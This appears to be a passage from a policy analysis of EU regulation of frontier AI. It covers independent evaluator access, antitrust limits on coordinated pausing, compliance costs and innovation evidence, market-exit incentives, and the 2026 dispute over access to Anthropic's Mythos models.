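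So far the access has been narrower than promised. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had started work with employee-like access and would publish its results. The team has six people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs calls this far too few to audit a frontier laboratory and compares the team with the large resident teams that examine big banks.

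OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo and two other evaluators on 16 November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of partners but finds that the terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at the company. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. They may publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI confirms it or they can establish it independently.

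OpenAI presents these agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Its signatories include Meta and xAI, which did not fully accept the EU's Code. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that abandons it risks only its reputation. Its commitments also don't limit how fast companies train models. El Financiero warns of "safety-washing", in which companies endorse good principles without showing that they meet any real standard.

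Amodei, the person most associated with voluntary restraint, does not think voluntary action is enough. In June, Anthropic called for binding audits of frontier models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In his second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He also denied that liability alone would be enough. His views therefore lend little support to leaving safety to the market, though his company might well gain from rules that smaller rivals struggle to meet.

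### When safety cooperation becomes a cartel

One private solution to the problem in the table is for the companies to agree to hold back together, but such an agreement could be illegal under EU law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and expressly mentions agreements that limit "technical development". A company that breaks this rule risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

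Huijts distinguishes cooperation on safety from coordination that limits output or protects established companies. He thinks carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be lawful if they do not hinder companies from entering the market or expanding. Sharing warnings about an attack, or methods for testing models, would normally be legally safe. El Financiero treats joint caps on computing power, moratoria on certain functions and agreed delays as harder cases.

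Developers who agree with each other to hold back dangerous capabilities risk large fines under EU competition law. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW EUR 875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though they had not fixed prices. Developers could argue that they were protecting the public, whereas the carmakers had kept pollution higher than necessary. They would still have to satisfy the exception in Article 101(3), which requires that an agreement bring progress from which consumers get a fair share, contain no unnecessary restrictions and leave real competition in place. A short, specific pause after the discovery of a dangerous flaw might qualify, but a general limit on growth agreed by the leading companies probably would not.

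Even exchanging information can breach competition law. European Law Blog notes that risk assessments and safety plans can reveal when a competitor will release a model and where it is investing. In a case about Portuguese banks, the Court of Justice accepted that an exchange required by law does not breach Article 101 insofar as it affects the market no more than compliance itself does. A developer can therefore send its report to the AI Office, but it should not swap drafts with a rival. Companies can also break the rule through an intermediary, so METR, which now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, will need to keep what it learns at one from reaching the other.

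Amodei asked the American government for mediation or a waiver from competition law. Holland & Knight explains that he did so because American courts may treat a bare agreement to slow development as a restriction of output, which is illegal whatever its motive. El Financiero reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission expressed "deep suspicion" of the request, while Justice Department officials took a friendlier view of safety cooperation. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some smaller technology companies fear a waiver would strengthen the largest ones. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the same objection more bluntly. In Europe, Perlman's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* (2026) reports that the head of competition enforcement argued in September that competition itself reduces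 the risks of AI.

An American waiver would not protect the companies in Europe anyway. In 1988 the Court of Justice rejected a similar defence from American pulp exporters, who relied on a US law that exempted export cartels from domestic competition rules. The Court answered that the law permitted their cartel but did not require it, so they could have obeyed both legal systems.

That distinction matters for the choice between voluntary and binding restraint. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, describes four versions of a scheme in which developers pause when a model shows dangerous capabilities. In the first, each company decides for itself under public pressure. This is lawful but leaves each company free to race. In the second, the companies agree to pause together, and in the third, they also share one auditor. Both could solve the problem in the table but may breach Article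 101. In the fourth, the law requires companies to test their models and to pause. A company that pauses because the law leaves it no choice has not made an agreement with its competitors.

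## The argument that more regulation would cost Europe innovation

A legal duty to pause would spare developers the risk of a cartel fine, but it would also cost them money, as would the other proposed duties. Critics of further regulation argue that these costs would weigh most on European and smaller companies, which would then innovate less. They expect Europe to grow more slowly as a result, and the loss to exceed the gain in safety. One can accept that new duties raise costs and still reject this conclusion, because a duty can be expensive without stopping anyone from building a model. Most of the evidence also comes from laws that bind a huge number of firms, whereas a frontier duty would bind a few dozen at most.

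### What compliance costs

*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) describes four ways regulation can slow innovation, drawn from the literature it reviews. Companies spend money on paperwork and lawyers instead of research. Waiting for approval slows the trial and error that improves products. Fixed compliance costs burden small firms more than large ones. Companies also put off investing while they are unsure what a law requires.

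Few public estimates of compliance costs exist for general-purpose models, and they cover only direct spending. The most useful is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which estimates the cost of complying with Parliament's draft Article 28b, the strictest text then under negotiation. The amounts in the third column are sums of the separate items in that analysis.

| Computation used for training | Investment in the model | Cost of compliance | Share of investment |
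|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | EUR 61 million | EUR 0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 operations | EUR 234 million | EUR 1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 operations | EUR 1,993 million | EUR 1.4 million | 0.07% |

For the smallest model, the estimate assumes that five extra people, on San Francisco salaries, spend three months on internal tests. It adds about EUR 100,000 for outside evaluators and EUR 360,000 for documentation and quality management. Larger models need longer tests, but documentation and quality management cost the same.

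The Future Society, which co-wrote November's open letter, recommends tougher duties in the same memo and calls the costs "negligible", so it had an interest in a low figure. Its assumptions about salaries are generous, but others lower the estimate. The memo assigns the full price of the chips to a single model. If a developer used the same hardware for four models of 10^25 operations, the share would rise from 0.42% to about 1.1%. The estimate also leaves out the cost of protecting a model's parameters from theft and any income lost through delay.

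It does not cover the final Act or the Code of Practice either. The Code gives no figure and says only that work on systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources", as *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* notes. Some of its commitments require permanent staff. A signatory has two days to report that its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. To meet the two-day deadline, a company needs people on call whether or not an incident occurs.

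Germany's Federal Statistical Office has estimated that compliance for a high-risk system costs about $600,000 at the start and $100,000 a year afterwards, but this is weak evidence of what compliance would cost for a frontier model.

Duties raise costs, but probably not by much compared with the cost of training. Even if The Future Society's figure is ten times too low, complying would cost about EUR 10 million for a model trained with 10^25 operations, or 4% of the investment.

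### Which European developers would pay

If a new duty cost every developer EUR 10 million a year, it would take 5% of a smaller company's EUR 200 million budget but only 0.05% of a larger company's EUR 20 billion budget. The smaller company could otherwise use that money to employ 50 engineers at EUR 200,000 each.

This disadvantage comes from a company's size rather than its nationality, because an American company has the same duties when it sells in Europe. But an American company can start earning at home before it complies with EU law, while a European one usually needs its home market from the beginning.

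The calculation matters only if smaller European developers are subject to the duty. In 2023 The Future Society counted six private companies with models trained using more than 10^24 operations: Anthropic, Baidu, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI. None was European, even though that threshold is a tenth of the one in the Act.

The European developer most likely to be in the stricter tier today is the French company Mistral. Its model Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, has 123 billion parameters, so by the 6 × N × D rule its training would exceed 10^25 operations if Mistral used more than about 13.6 trillion tokens. Mistral has not published the number, but the research group Epoch AI has estimated the computation at about 2 × 10^25 operations. The German company Aleph Alpha, once mentioned alongside Mistral, turned in 2024 from building its own large models towards software that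 helps customers use AI. So very few European developers are likely to be in the stricter tier.

Mistral is also no longer a small start-up. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML invested EUR 1.3 billion in it in 2025, according to Technopolis Group's *Reclaiming Europe’s AI narrative* (2026). If a legal duty cost Mistral EUR 10 million a year, each year's cost would be less than 1% of that investment.

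The think tank interface explains that European developers below the threshold have only the lighter duties on documentation and copyright, and that the Code gives them a standard form for the documentation. Companies that adapt someone else's model are usually exempt from even these duties, because under the Commission's guidelines they generally become providers only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the adaptation would have to use more than 1.2 × 10^25.

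A further rule for models with systemic risk would therefore not apply to most of Europe's AI companies. It could still hurt a European challenger just as it began to catch up. Legislators could reduce this problem by applying the rule only to models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

### The Draghi report and the campaign for delay

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, gave the competitiveness argument much of its present influence in a report for the European Commission in September 2024. According to Tomić and Dragičević's summary, he names regulation among the main causes of Europe's lag because complying with all the rules together moves resources from research to documentation. His report counts around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks.

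This is a stronger objection to a new rule than the cost of that rule alone, because a company has to comply with all the laws together, and each may look cheap to the officials who drafted it. But the objection applies most strongly to a medium-sized firm that handles personal data, sells a connected device and uses AI to recruit staff. In September 2025 Draghi himself asked for a pause in the rules for high-risk systems, but acknowledged that the Code and the Commission's guidelines had made the responsibilities of model developers clearer.

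In a July 2025 open letter, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act with a two-year pause covering general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. In another open letter, more than thirty founders and investors warned that the Act risked creating a "fragmented, unpredictable regulatory environment", Vestbee reports. The Commission refused to postpone the duties for general-purpose models, according to ComplianceHub's *EU Publishes Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Within days of the July letter, Mistral announced that it would sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

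Letters like these are good evidence of what executives want, but not of what a law costs. The executives' concern about uncertainty over the high-risk rules was reasonable, and the Digital Omnibus later postponed those rules. But Mistral's signature suggests that it could accept the duties on models, even though it would have preferred them later.

France and Germany have made similar arguments since the Act was under negotiation. In November 2023, they and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for the models themselves. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wanted the law to regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. In December, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that Europe might end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. Parliament and the Council nevertheless agreed on binding rules for models, in Chapter V of the Act.

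More recently, both governments have complained mainly about other parts of the Act. In November 2025 Macron and Merz supported a one-year delay to the rules for high-risk systems, and in 2026 Merz sought his exemption for industrial uses. Yet Germany also signed September's call for mandatory testing of frontier models, while France, which has Mistral to protect, did not. The German government seems more worried about rules for its own manufacturers than about rules for AI developers in California.

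### What happened after earlier laws

The most careful evidence that rules can deter innovation comes from a study of French labour law. A company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, establish a health and safety committee and take on several other duties. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) studied 182,347 French companies between 1994 and 2007, all of which had between 10 and 100 employees when they entered the data.

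The share of companies with a patent rises steadily with size, then drops just below 50 employees. Companies near that size might differ in other ways, so the three economists also studied how companies responded when demand grew in their export markets. On average, a 10% larger market led to about 1.1% more patents, but companies with 45 to 49 employees responded much less, apparently because they did not want to reach 50. Using a model of the whole economy, the economists estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

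The drop near the threshold is convincing. The 5.7% figure is less certain, because it depends on a model that extends the result to companies far from the threshold. Aghion and colleagues also found that the rules discouraged incremental inventions but not radical ones. A company that is going to cross the threshold anyway has reason to attempt a radical one.

The AI Act also has a threshold, although labour law has little else in common with tests for dangerous capabilities. A European developer might, for example, have to choose between training a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, which would stay in the lighter tier, and spending more on one with 1.5 × 10^25, which would earn an extra EUR 6 million a year after training costs. It would build the larger model if the stricter duties cost EUR 1 million a year, but not if they cost EUR 10 million. The threshold would hardly affect a developer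 planning a model of 10^27 operations. It is therefore a greater threat to companies catching up than to the leaders, and raising it to 10^26 would only shift the problem to larger models.

Critics also often cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. They conclude that the law drove out about a third of the apps and cut the number of new ones by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total, which implies that many of the missing apps would have been popular. They estimate that the benefit to users fell by about a third in the long run.

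Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) believe that Google caused much of this fall. Around the same time, Google was removing outdated apps and apps without a privacy policy from its store. The number of apps fell by 116,654 on one day in March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR began to apply. Apple's store, which the GDPR also covered, saw no comparable fall. Janßen and colleagues had ruled out other changes in Google's policies because of their timing, but according to the Oxford researchers they missed this one. Janßen and colleagues also had no good comparison group, since the GDPR covers any app that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever its developer is based.

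The same paper contains evidence that does not depend on Google's conduct. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The law evidently deterred some developers, though its true effect may be much smaller than the loss of a third of all apps. Many apps earn almost nothing, so even a modest legal bill can make them not worth keeping, but a developer is unlikely to abandon a EUR 234 million model over a bill of EUR 1 million.

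Investors also seem to have reacted to the GDPR. Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture capital deals (investments in young companies in return for shares) in Europe and elsewhere between January 2014 and April 2019. After the law took effect, the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, and by about 30% for companies less than three years old, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), from the study's publisher, INFORMS. The fall was largest in the first six months.

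A follow-up paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), separates American investors from European ones. The number of EU deals led by Americans fell by 20.6%. The 13% fall among European investors was not statistically significant. Americans also became more likely to invest alongside a European partner, presumably because the partner understood the law better. Two of the four authors acknowledge support from Data Catalyst, an American policy group.

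This kind of comparison can overstate Europe's loss. Suppose Europe and America each have 100 deals, and investors move ten from Europe to America, leaving Europe with 90 and America with 110. Europe has lost 10% of its deals, but the comparison with America makes the loss look like 18%. This effect cannot explain the whole result, because the earlier study found a similar gap between Europe and the rest of the world.

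This is the GDPR finding most relevant to frontier AI, because European model developers need a lot of capital and Mistral's early backers included American funds. An unclear new duty might make such investors hesitate even if complying later turned out to be cheap. But the GDPR left thousands of young companies unsure whether their basic way of earning money was legal, and a duty to accept an auditor would raise far less doubt of that kind, at least if the law defined the auditor's powers precisely.

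### Evidence on the AI Act itself

Tomić and Dragičević tested the AI Act's effect on innovation directly, using applications to the European Patent Office. They compared the average for 2016 to 2020 with 2021, the year the Commission proposed the Act. Applications for core AI inventions grew by 98% in the EU, 79% in the United States and 102% in the rest of the world. The EU was also ahead of the United States among inventions with applicants or inventors in several countries, which the researchers treat as higher quality.

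This shows only that the proposal did not deter inventors within a few months. The data cover just one year after the starting point. No company had to comply with the proposal in 2021, and the duties for general-purpose models began four years later. The Union was also offering large subsidies for chips and digital research in the same period, so even a longer series could not easily separate the law's effect from that of the subsidies.

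Patents are an awkward measure of innovation in frontier AI because developers tend to keep their training methods secret, and a company could release a world-leading model without filing a patent. A better study would compare the release dates, spending and staff of developers just above and just below the Act's threshold, but so few European developers are near it that such a study might never produce a firm answer.

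Tomić and Dragičević also examined the GDPR and found that after 2018, European patent applications in privacy technology grew by 23%, against 47% in America. Among higher-quality inventions, however, Europe grew by 71% and America by 44%. Firms may have stopped filing minor applications and concentrated on valuable ones. Safety duties could similarly move some research towards better tests and safeguards, though these inventions may not bring Europe its own frontier model.

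### Bradford's reply

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues that Europe can regulate technology and still innovate. She attributes Europe's lag mainly to weak capital markets, a fragmented single market, harsh insolvency laws and a failure to attract talent. Amazon, Google and Facebook all grew large before the GDPR existed, which supports her argument.

The shortage of venture capital is the clearest of these obstacles. Over the past decade, annual venture capital investment averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States, according to Jia and colleagues. Since 2013, the United States has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion, while the EU has had 11. This gap matters especially in AI, which receives nearly half of venture funding worldwide, according to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025).

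Fragmentation means a start-up expanding from Lisbon to Warsaw still faces different company, tax and employment laws. Insolvency law affects who is willing to start a company. An American whose business fails can often clear personal debts within months, while doing so in parts of Europe has traditionally taken years. A 2019 EU directive set a three-year limit on how long honest entrepreneurs must wait to clear their debts.

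Tomić and Dragičević tried to measure how much several such factors matter. They used data from 33 countries between 2005 and 2023 to explain why the EU spends a smaller share of its income on research and development than the United States.

| Factor | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|
| Fragmented capital markets | 51% |
| Fewer high-tech industries | 48% |
| Public spending on research | 34% |
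| Less venture capital | 12% |
| Less integrated market | 8% |
| Stricter regulation | 1.7% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because the factors overlap. The margin of error for regulation runs from −4% to 9.7%, so the true effect could be zero.

The 1.7% isn't decisive, because it comes from an OECD index that mainly covers licences, state ownership, barriers to competition and similar matters, not data protection or AI law. Also, if rules discourage people from founding high-tech companies, that effect would appear in the table as "fewer high-tech industries". The figures support Bradford's view that capital matters a great deal, but they can't show that digital regulation matters little.

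The evidence on talent is also weaker than it looks. According to Tomić and Dragičević, inventors in the United States contributed to about 98 AI patent applications from European companies in 2022, while inventors in the EU contributed to about 77 from American companies. The two researchers see this as evidence against a brain drain, but they classify inventors by where they live. A French engineer who has moved to San Francisco therefore counts as American, so these data can't be used to measure the departures that worry Draghi.

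Another rule could still do harm even if Bradford is right about the causes of the existing gap, because a company that struggles to raise money will find a fixed cost harder to bear than one with rich investors. Her argument is strongest on priorities, because a government that wants a European frontier developer could both make capital easier to raise and save that developer EUR 1 million in compliance costs, but would achieve more with the first.

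### Whether regulation helps adoption

Some supporters of the AI Act go further and claim that it gives Europe an advantage. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that works closely with the AI Office, argues that companies prefer a single European rulebook to the patchwork in America, where states have passed more than 35 AI-related laws. Clear rules should also save companies from having to withdraw or rebuild products after launch because of legal problems. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) suggests that the Act could make Europe less dependent on American suppliers, but only if capital-market reform accompanies it.

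Europe has room to use more AI. The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (October 2025) reported that only 13.5% of EU businesses used AI. In healthcare, the strategy lists distrust among professionals as an obstacle, along with poor data, uneven infrastructure and a lack of skills.

Most of that distrust concerns how a product performs in use. A doctor wants to know whether a system misses tumours and who is responsible if it does. The rules for high-risk systems and medical devices cover both questions. Requiring the model's developer to test whether it could help someone make biological weapons would do little to reassure her about a scan. Frontier duties could support adoption indirectly by preventing an accident that turned the public against AI, but this benefit is hard to measure and nobody should count on it to offset the burden of the duties.

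Legal certainty is a better argument, though it does not always favour new rules. Companies can plan for one EU duty more easily than for 27 national ones. But Parliament and the Council amended the Act in 2026, before many of its rules had begun to apply, and reopening it soon afterwards would leave companies unsure which version to prepare for.

### What different duties would cost

The effect on innovation depends heavily on which duty legislators choose. Independent verification resembles the work that The Future Society priced, so it would probably cost each developer a few million euros a year, or more if auditors needed secure access to a model's internals. Any developer that can train a frontier model can afford this, and the evidence gives little reason to expect it to reduce innovation.

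Prior approval would be more expensive because developers would lose time. If a better model usually replaces the current one after eight months, a two-month wait for approval takes away a quarter of the time the developer can sell it at the front of the market. A company with sales of EUR 100 million in those eight months would lose about EUR 25 million, and one with sales of EUR 10 billion would lose about EUR 2.5 billion, so approval would hurt large developers as well as small ones. It would also slow the trial and error by which developers learn from their customers.

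Making liability claims easier would cost careful developers little in most years, but a small company might be unable to get insurance against a rare but enormous claim. A limit on the pace of AI development would reduce innovation by design, so its supporters have to argue that the benefits justify the lost progress.

The evidence supports the claim that verification duties raise costs. It gives only limited support to the claim that those costs fall mainly on Europeans, because so few European developers are above the threshold. The evidence that such a duty would noticeably reduce innovation or growth is weak. On costs alone, critics have a better case against prior approval and a strong one against limits on pace.

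None of these studies shows that the loss would exceed the gain in safety, because they measure only the loss. Aghion and colleagues do not put a value on what French workers gain from a health and safety committee, and Janßen and colleagues leave out the benefits of privacy. The same gap exists for AI, where the cost of an audit is much easier to estimate than the value of preventing an attack.

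## Whether stricter rules would reduce Europe's access to frontier models

Stricter safety duties could also reduce Europeans' access to models developed elsewhere. The Record notes that no frontier AI laboratory is based in the EU, and European developers together earn about 1% of what their American counterparts do, according to Agenda Digitale's *Intelligenza artificiale, la via per la sovranità secondo l'AI Office*. Critics of stricter rules fear that American and Chinese developers would launch later in Europe, leave out features or stay away. European companies would then have weaker tools than their competitors, and European hospitals would have to defend themselves against attackers who have better ones.

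Supporters of regulation reply that the EU market is too large for developers to give up. They expect companies to comply, and to follow EU rules everywhere when it is cheaper to keep one version of a product.

### What a developer would give up by leaving

Suppose a provider earns 20% of its turnover in the EU at a margin of 25%. If it left, it would give up a yearly profit worth

0.20 × 0.25 = 5%

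of its worldwide turnover. The maximum fine is 3%, so even a provider that paid the maximum every year would keep 2% by staying. More generally, the yearly gain from staying is

B = s × m × (1 − w) − c − f

where s is the EU's share of turnover, m the margin on EU sales, w the share of EU profit lost through late launches, c the cost of compliance and f the average yearly fine, the last two as shares of worldwide turnover. With s at 20%, the result changes as follows:

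| Margin | Lost to late launches | Compliance | Fines | Gain from staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | none | none | none | 5% |
| 25% | none | none | one maximum fine a year | 2% |
| 25% | a quarter of EU profit | 0.5% | one maximum fine a year | 0.25% |
| 25% | none | none | two maximum fines a year | −1% |
| 10% | a quarter of EU profit | 0.5% | none | 1% |
| 10% | a quarter of EU profit | 0.5% | one maximum fine every two years | −0.5% |

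The cost of compliance alone hardly affects whether a company stays in the EU. For a company with a turnover of EUR 40 billion, 0.5% of turnover is EUR 200 million a year, far above any estimate of what the present duties cost. Profit margins matter much more, because if the margin is below 15%, a maximum fine every year would exceed the company's entire EU profit. But a company can avoid fines by obeying the law, and leaving would not cancel a fine for past conduct.

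The margin in this calculation is the company's EU sales minus the costs it would save by leaving. It would save the cost of running the model for Europeans but not the cost of training it, so a developer that loses money overall can still have a good reason to stay.

A shortage of chips weakens developers' incentive to stay in Europe. Nič (2026) explains in *Evropa a špičková AI* that developers cannot build computing capacity fast enough to meet demand, so their profits need not depend on serving Europe. If a company could sell 80% of its European capacity to customers elsewhere at the same margin, leaving would cost it only 1% of turnover.

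Most companies can withhold or delay a single model without leaving the EU market. If a new model would raise EU profit by 10% during its eight months at the front of the market, withholding it from the EU would cost the company about 0.33% of its worldwide turnover, and launching it there two months late would cost about 0.08%. A company might accept a loss of that size to resolve a legal doubt that would never make it leave Europe.

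Large groups have even more reason for caution. If AI sales in the EU make up 1% of a group's turnover and have a 25% profit margin, they earn a profit equal to 0.25% of group turnover a year. The maximum fine, 3% of the whole group's turnover, would equal twelve years of that profit.

The effect on access also depends on the kind of duty. Requiring approval before release would delay even a developer eager to launch in Europe, but requiring an audit might not.

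### When companies apply EU rules everywhere

Anu Bradford, who named the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article, gives five conditions under which EU rules spread through the market: a large market, an authority able to enforce the rules, strict standards, a target that cannot easily move elsewhere, and a product that is costly to split into regional versions.

Apple's responses to two EU laws show how much the last condition matters. When one law required a common charging port, Apple put it in iPhones worldwide because separate production lines would have been expensive. The other law required Apple to allow rival app stores, which it did in Europe while keeping its old rules in America, because software can easily detect a customer's location.

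A developer trains a frontier model once, so tests for dangerous capabilities, better protection of the parameters and most safety training benefit users everywhere, but it can easily vary release dates and features by country. EU duties are therefore more likely to spread beyond Europe if they cover how a company builds and tests a model rather than when it may sell it. Of Bradford's conditions for EU rules to spread, the EU is weakest on enforcement, because the AI Office's safety unit is so small.

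EU rules can also spread when foreign legislators copy them. California's Senate Bill 53, signed two months after the Code of Practice appeared, relies on safety frameworks and incident reports, as the Code does. But several companies had such frameworks before either text existed, so the resemblance is weak evidence of Europe's influence.

### Delays and refusals so far

Companies have repeatedly launched AI products late in Europe, mostly because of data protection or competition law.

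| Product | What happened | Reason given | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI blocked it in Italy for four weeks in April 2023 | Order from the Italian data protection authority | GDPR |
| Google's chatbot Bard | EU launch in July 2023, almost four months after the US and Britain | Talks with privacy regulators; the Irish authority had asked for more information | GDPR |
| Meta's AI assistant | Meta paused the launch in June 2024 and released a reduced version in March 2025 | Irish regulator's request about training on users' posts | GDPR |
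| Meta's Llama models that process images | Licences since 2024 exclude companies based in the EU | "Unpredictable" European regulation | Mainly the GDPR |
| Apple's AI features for iPhones | EU launch in spring 2025, five months after the US | Duty to open its systems to competitors | Digital Markets Act |

Meta's reason is vague enough to include the AI Act, but Axios reported at the time that the company's problem was training on Europeans' data under the GDPR. In other cases the cause is less clear. The licence for HunyuanVideo, a model by the Chinese company Tencent, excludes the EU, Britain and South Korea without explanation. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the EU in February 2025, almost three months after the American launch, but Britain, which has no AI Act, waited just as long.

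In May 2023, before the AI Act was law, Sam Altman made the clearest threat over it, saying OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave, and it has since signed the Code. Few developers, if any, appear to have withheld a frontier model and named the Act's duties for such models as the reason. This is limited evidence that the Act hasn't reduced access, because companies don't have to explain a delay and the Commission gained the power to fine them only four months ago. The GDPR cases also show that regulators can delay a launch by asking questions, without imposing a fine.

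When developers withhold from the EU a model that anyone can download, they lose customers more than they reduce danger, because criminals will ignore a licence such as Meta's that careful European companies respect. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, similarly argues that requiring the Chinese developer DeepSeek to appoint a representative in the EU gives officials little control once people copy a model's files among themselves.

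### Who kept Mythos from Europe

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking skills, was the frontier model Europeans had most trouble getting access to in 2026. In April Anthropic released it only to a small, mainly American group of companies, so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model that month, but The Decoder reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency could only discuss it with Anthropic.

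The Commission asked for access for weeks and sent officials to San Francisco. According to CPO Magazine, Anthropic made an offer to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the end of May, and on 2 June confirmed that ENISA would be among 150 organisations from some 15 countries to join its access programme, Project Glasswing. The two sides still had to agree on the scope of access and secure arrangements at the European end, although some headlines announced that the EU already had access. Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* reports that Anthropic had also told the Commission it needed permission from the American government.

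On 12 June the US government went further and ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5, which was on general sale, has the same underlying capabilities as Mythos 5 but more safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign staff, so Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and it argued that the flaws found with this technique were minor and that other public models could find them too.

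*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies got Mythos back first, and that customers worldwide could use Fable again around 1 July. ENISA had to wait longer. *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the agency was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, more than three months after the offer, but would not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

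EU rules explain little of this. The AI Act applied equally to OpenAI, which was already sharing its restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with the AI Office and European governments and businesses in May. By September ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Britain, which is not covered by the Act, also lost access to Fable in June, and its institute did not get Mythos 5.1 either. The better explanation is Anthropic's security policy, followed by the American government's restrictions.

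Regulation may still have had some effect. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have preferred to let the British institute evaluate their models because it has no regulatory power. A limited preview can also count as placing a model on the Union market if European companies take part, which would trigger the duties of Article 55. A cautious developer could avoid those duties by inviting only American companies, though nothing in the Mythos case shows that Anthropic reasoned this way.

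In the spring, a European Commission spokesman said the AI Office would use its powers from August to obtain Mythos if necessary, according to IAPP. Those powers let officials evaluate a model that the Act covers, but they do not entitle a bank or hospital to use it. The planned Blueprint on access will cover such users but will not bind developers. It should also say what the EU will do if a company or a foreign government withdraws a model. The Commission is also considering buying access jointly with member states.

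The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that if access and evaluation procedures differ widely between countries, they could slow the release of tools that defenders need. This is a good argument for accepting test results from trusted foreign institutes, but a weaker one against European testing, because the EU had no such procedure in April and still went without the model.

### American pressure over digital rules

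Washington could also respond to stricter rules in ways that no developer would choose. Much of its pressure has concerned trade:

- In April 2025 the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the draft Code of Practice.
- In August 2025 the two sides agreed in a joint statement to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". Days later Donald Trump threatened countries whose digital rules hurt American companies with extra tariffs and with limits on exports of American technology and chips.
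- In December 2025, after the Commission fined X, the US trade representative threatened restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral among them. The State Department also barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind several of the EU's digital laws, from entering the country.

The Commission published the Code and fined X despite US pressure, so pressure does not always work. But retaliation would fall largely on people who have nothing to do with AI. The EU exported about EUR 530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. One extra percentage point of tariff on those goods would cost EUR 5.3 billion a year, shared between European exporters and American buyers. Compliance costs far less, at a few million euros per model.

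The order of June 2026 showed that the US government can cut Europeans off from a model within hours, although the order cited national security and was not aimed at Europe. Greenberg Traurig, an American law firm, notes that such an order can also cover company software that sends requests to the model automatically, and that future frontier models could face similar orders. The US government could use this power in a dispute over regulation. EU legislators would have to count that as a risk of imposing new duties, though giving up the duties would not protect Europe from another security order.

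### Buying a guarantee

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, published on 14 September 2026, treats secure access as Europe's first need. Monika Schnitzer, who chairs the German government's council of economic experts, convened the expert council behind it. Its members include the economist Philippe Aghion, the former Commission vice-president Margrethe Vestager and Yoshua Bengio. Their strategy is for a scenario they admit is uncertain, in which AI changes the economy, science and geopolitics before 2030, faster than any earlier technology did. The paper is not a consensus text, so a contributor may reject parts of it.

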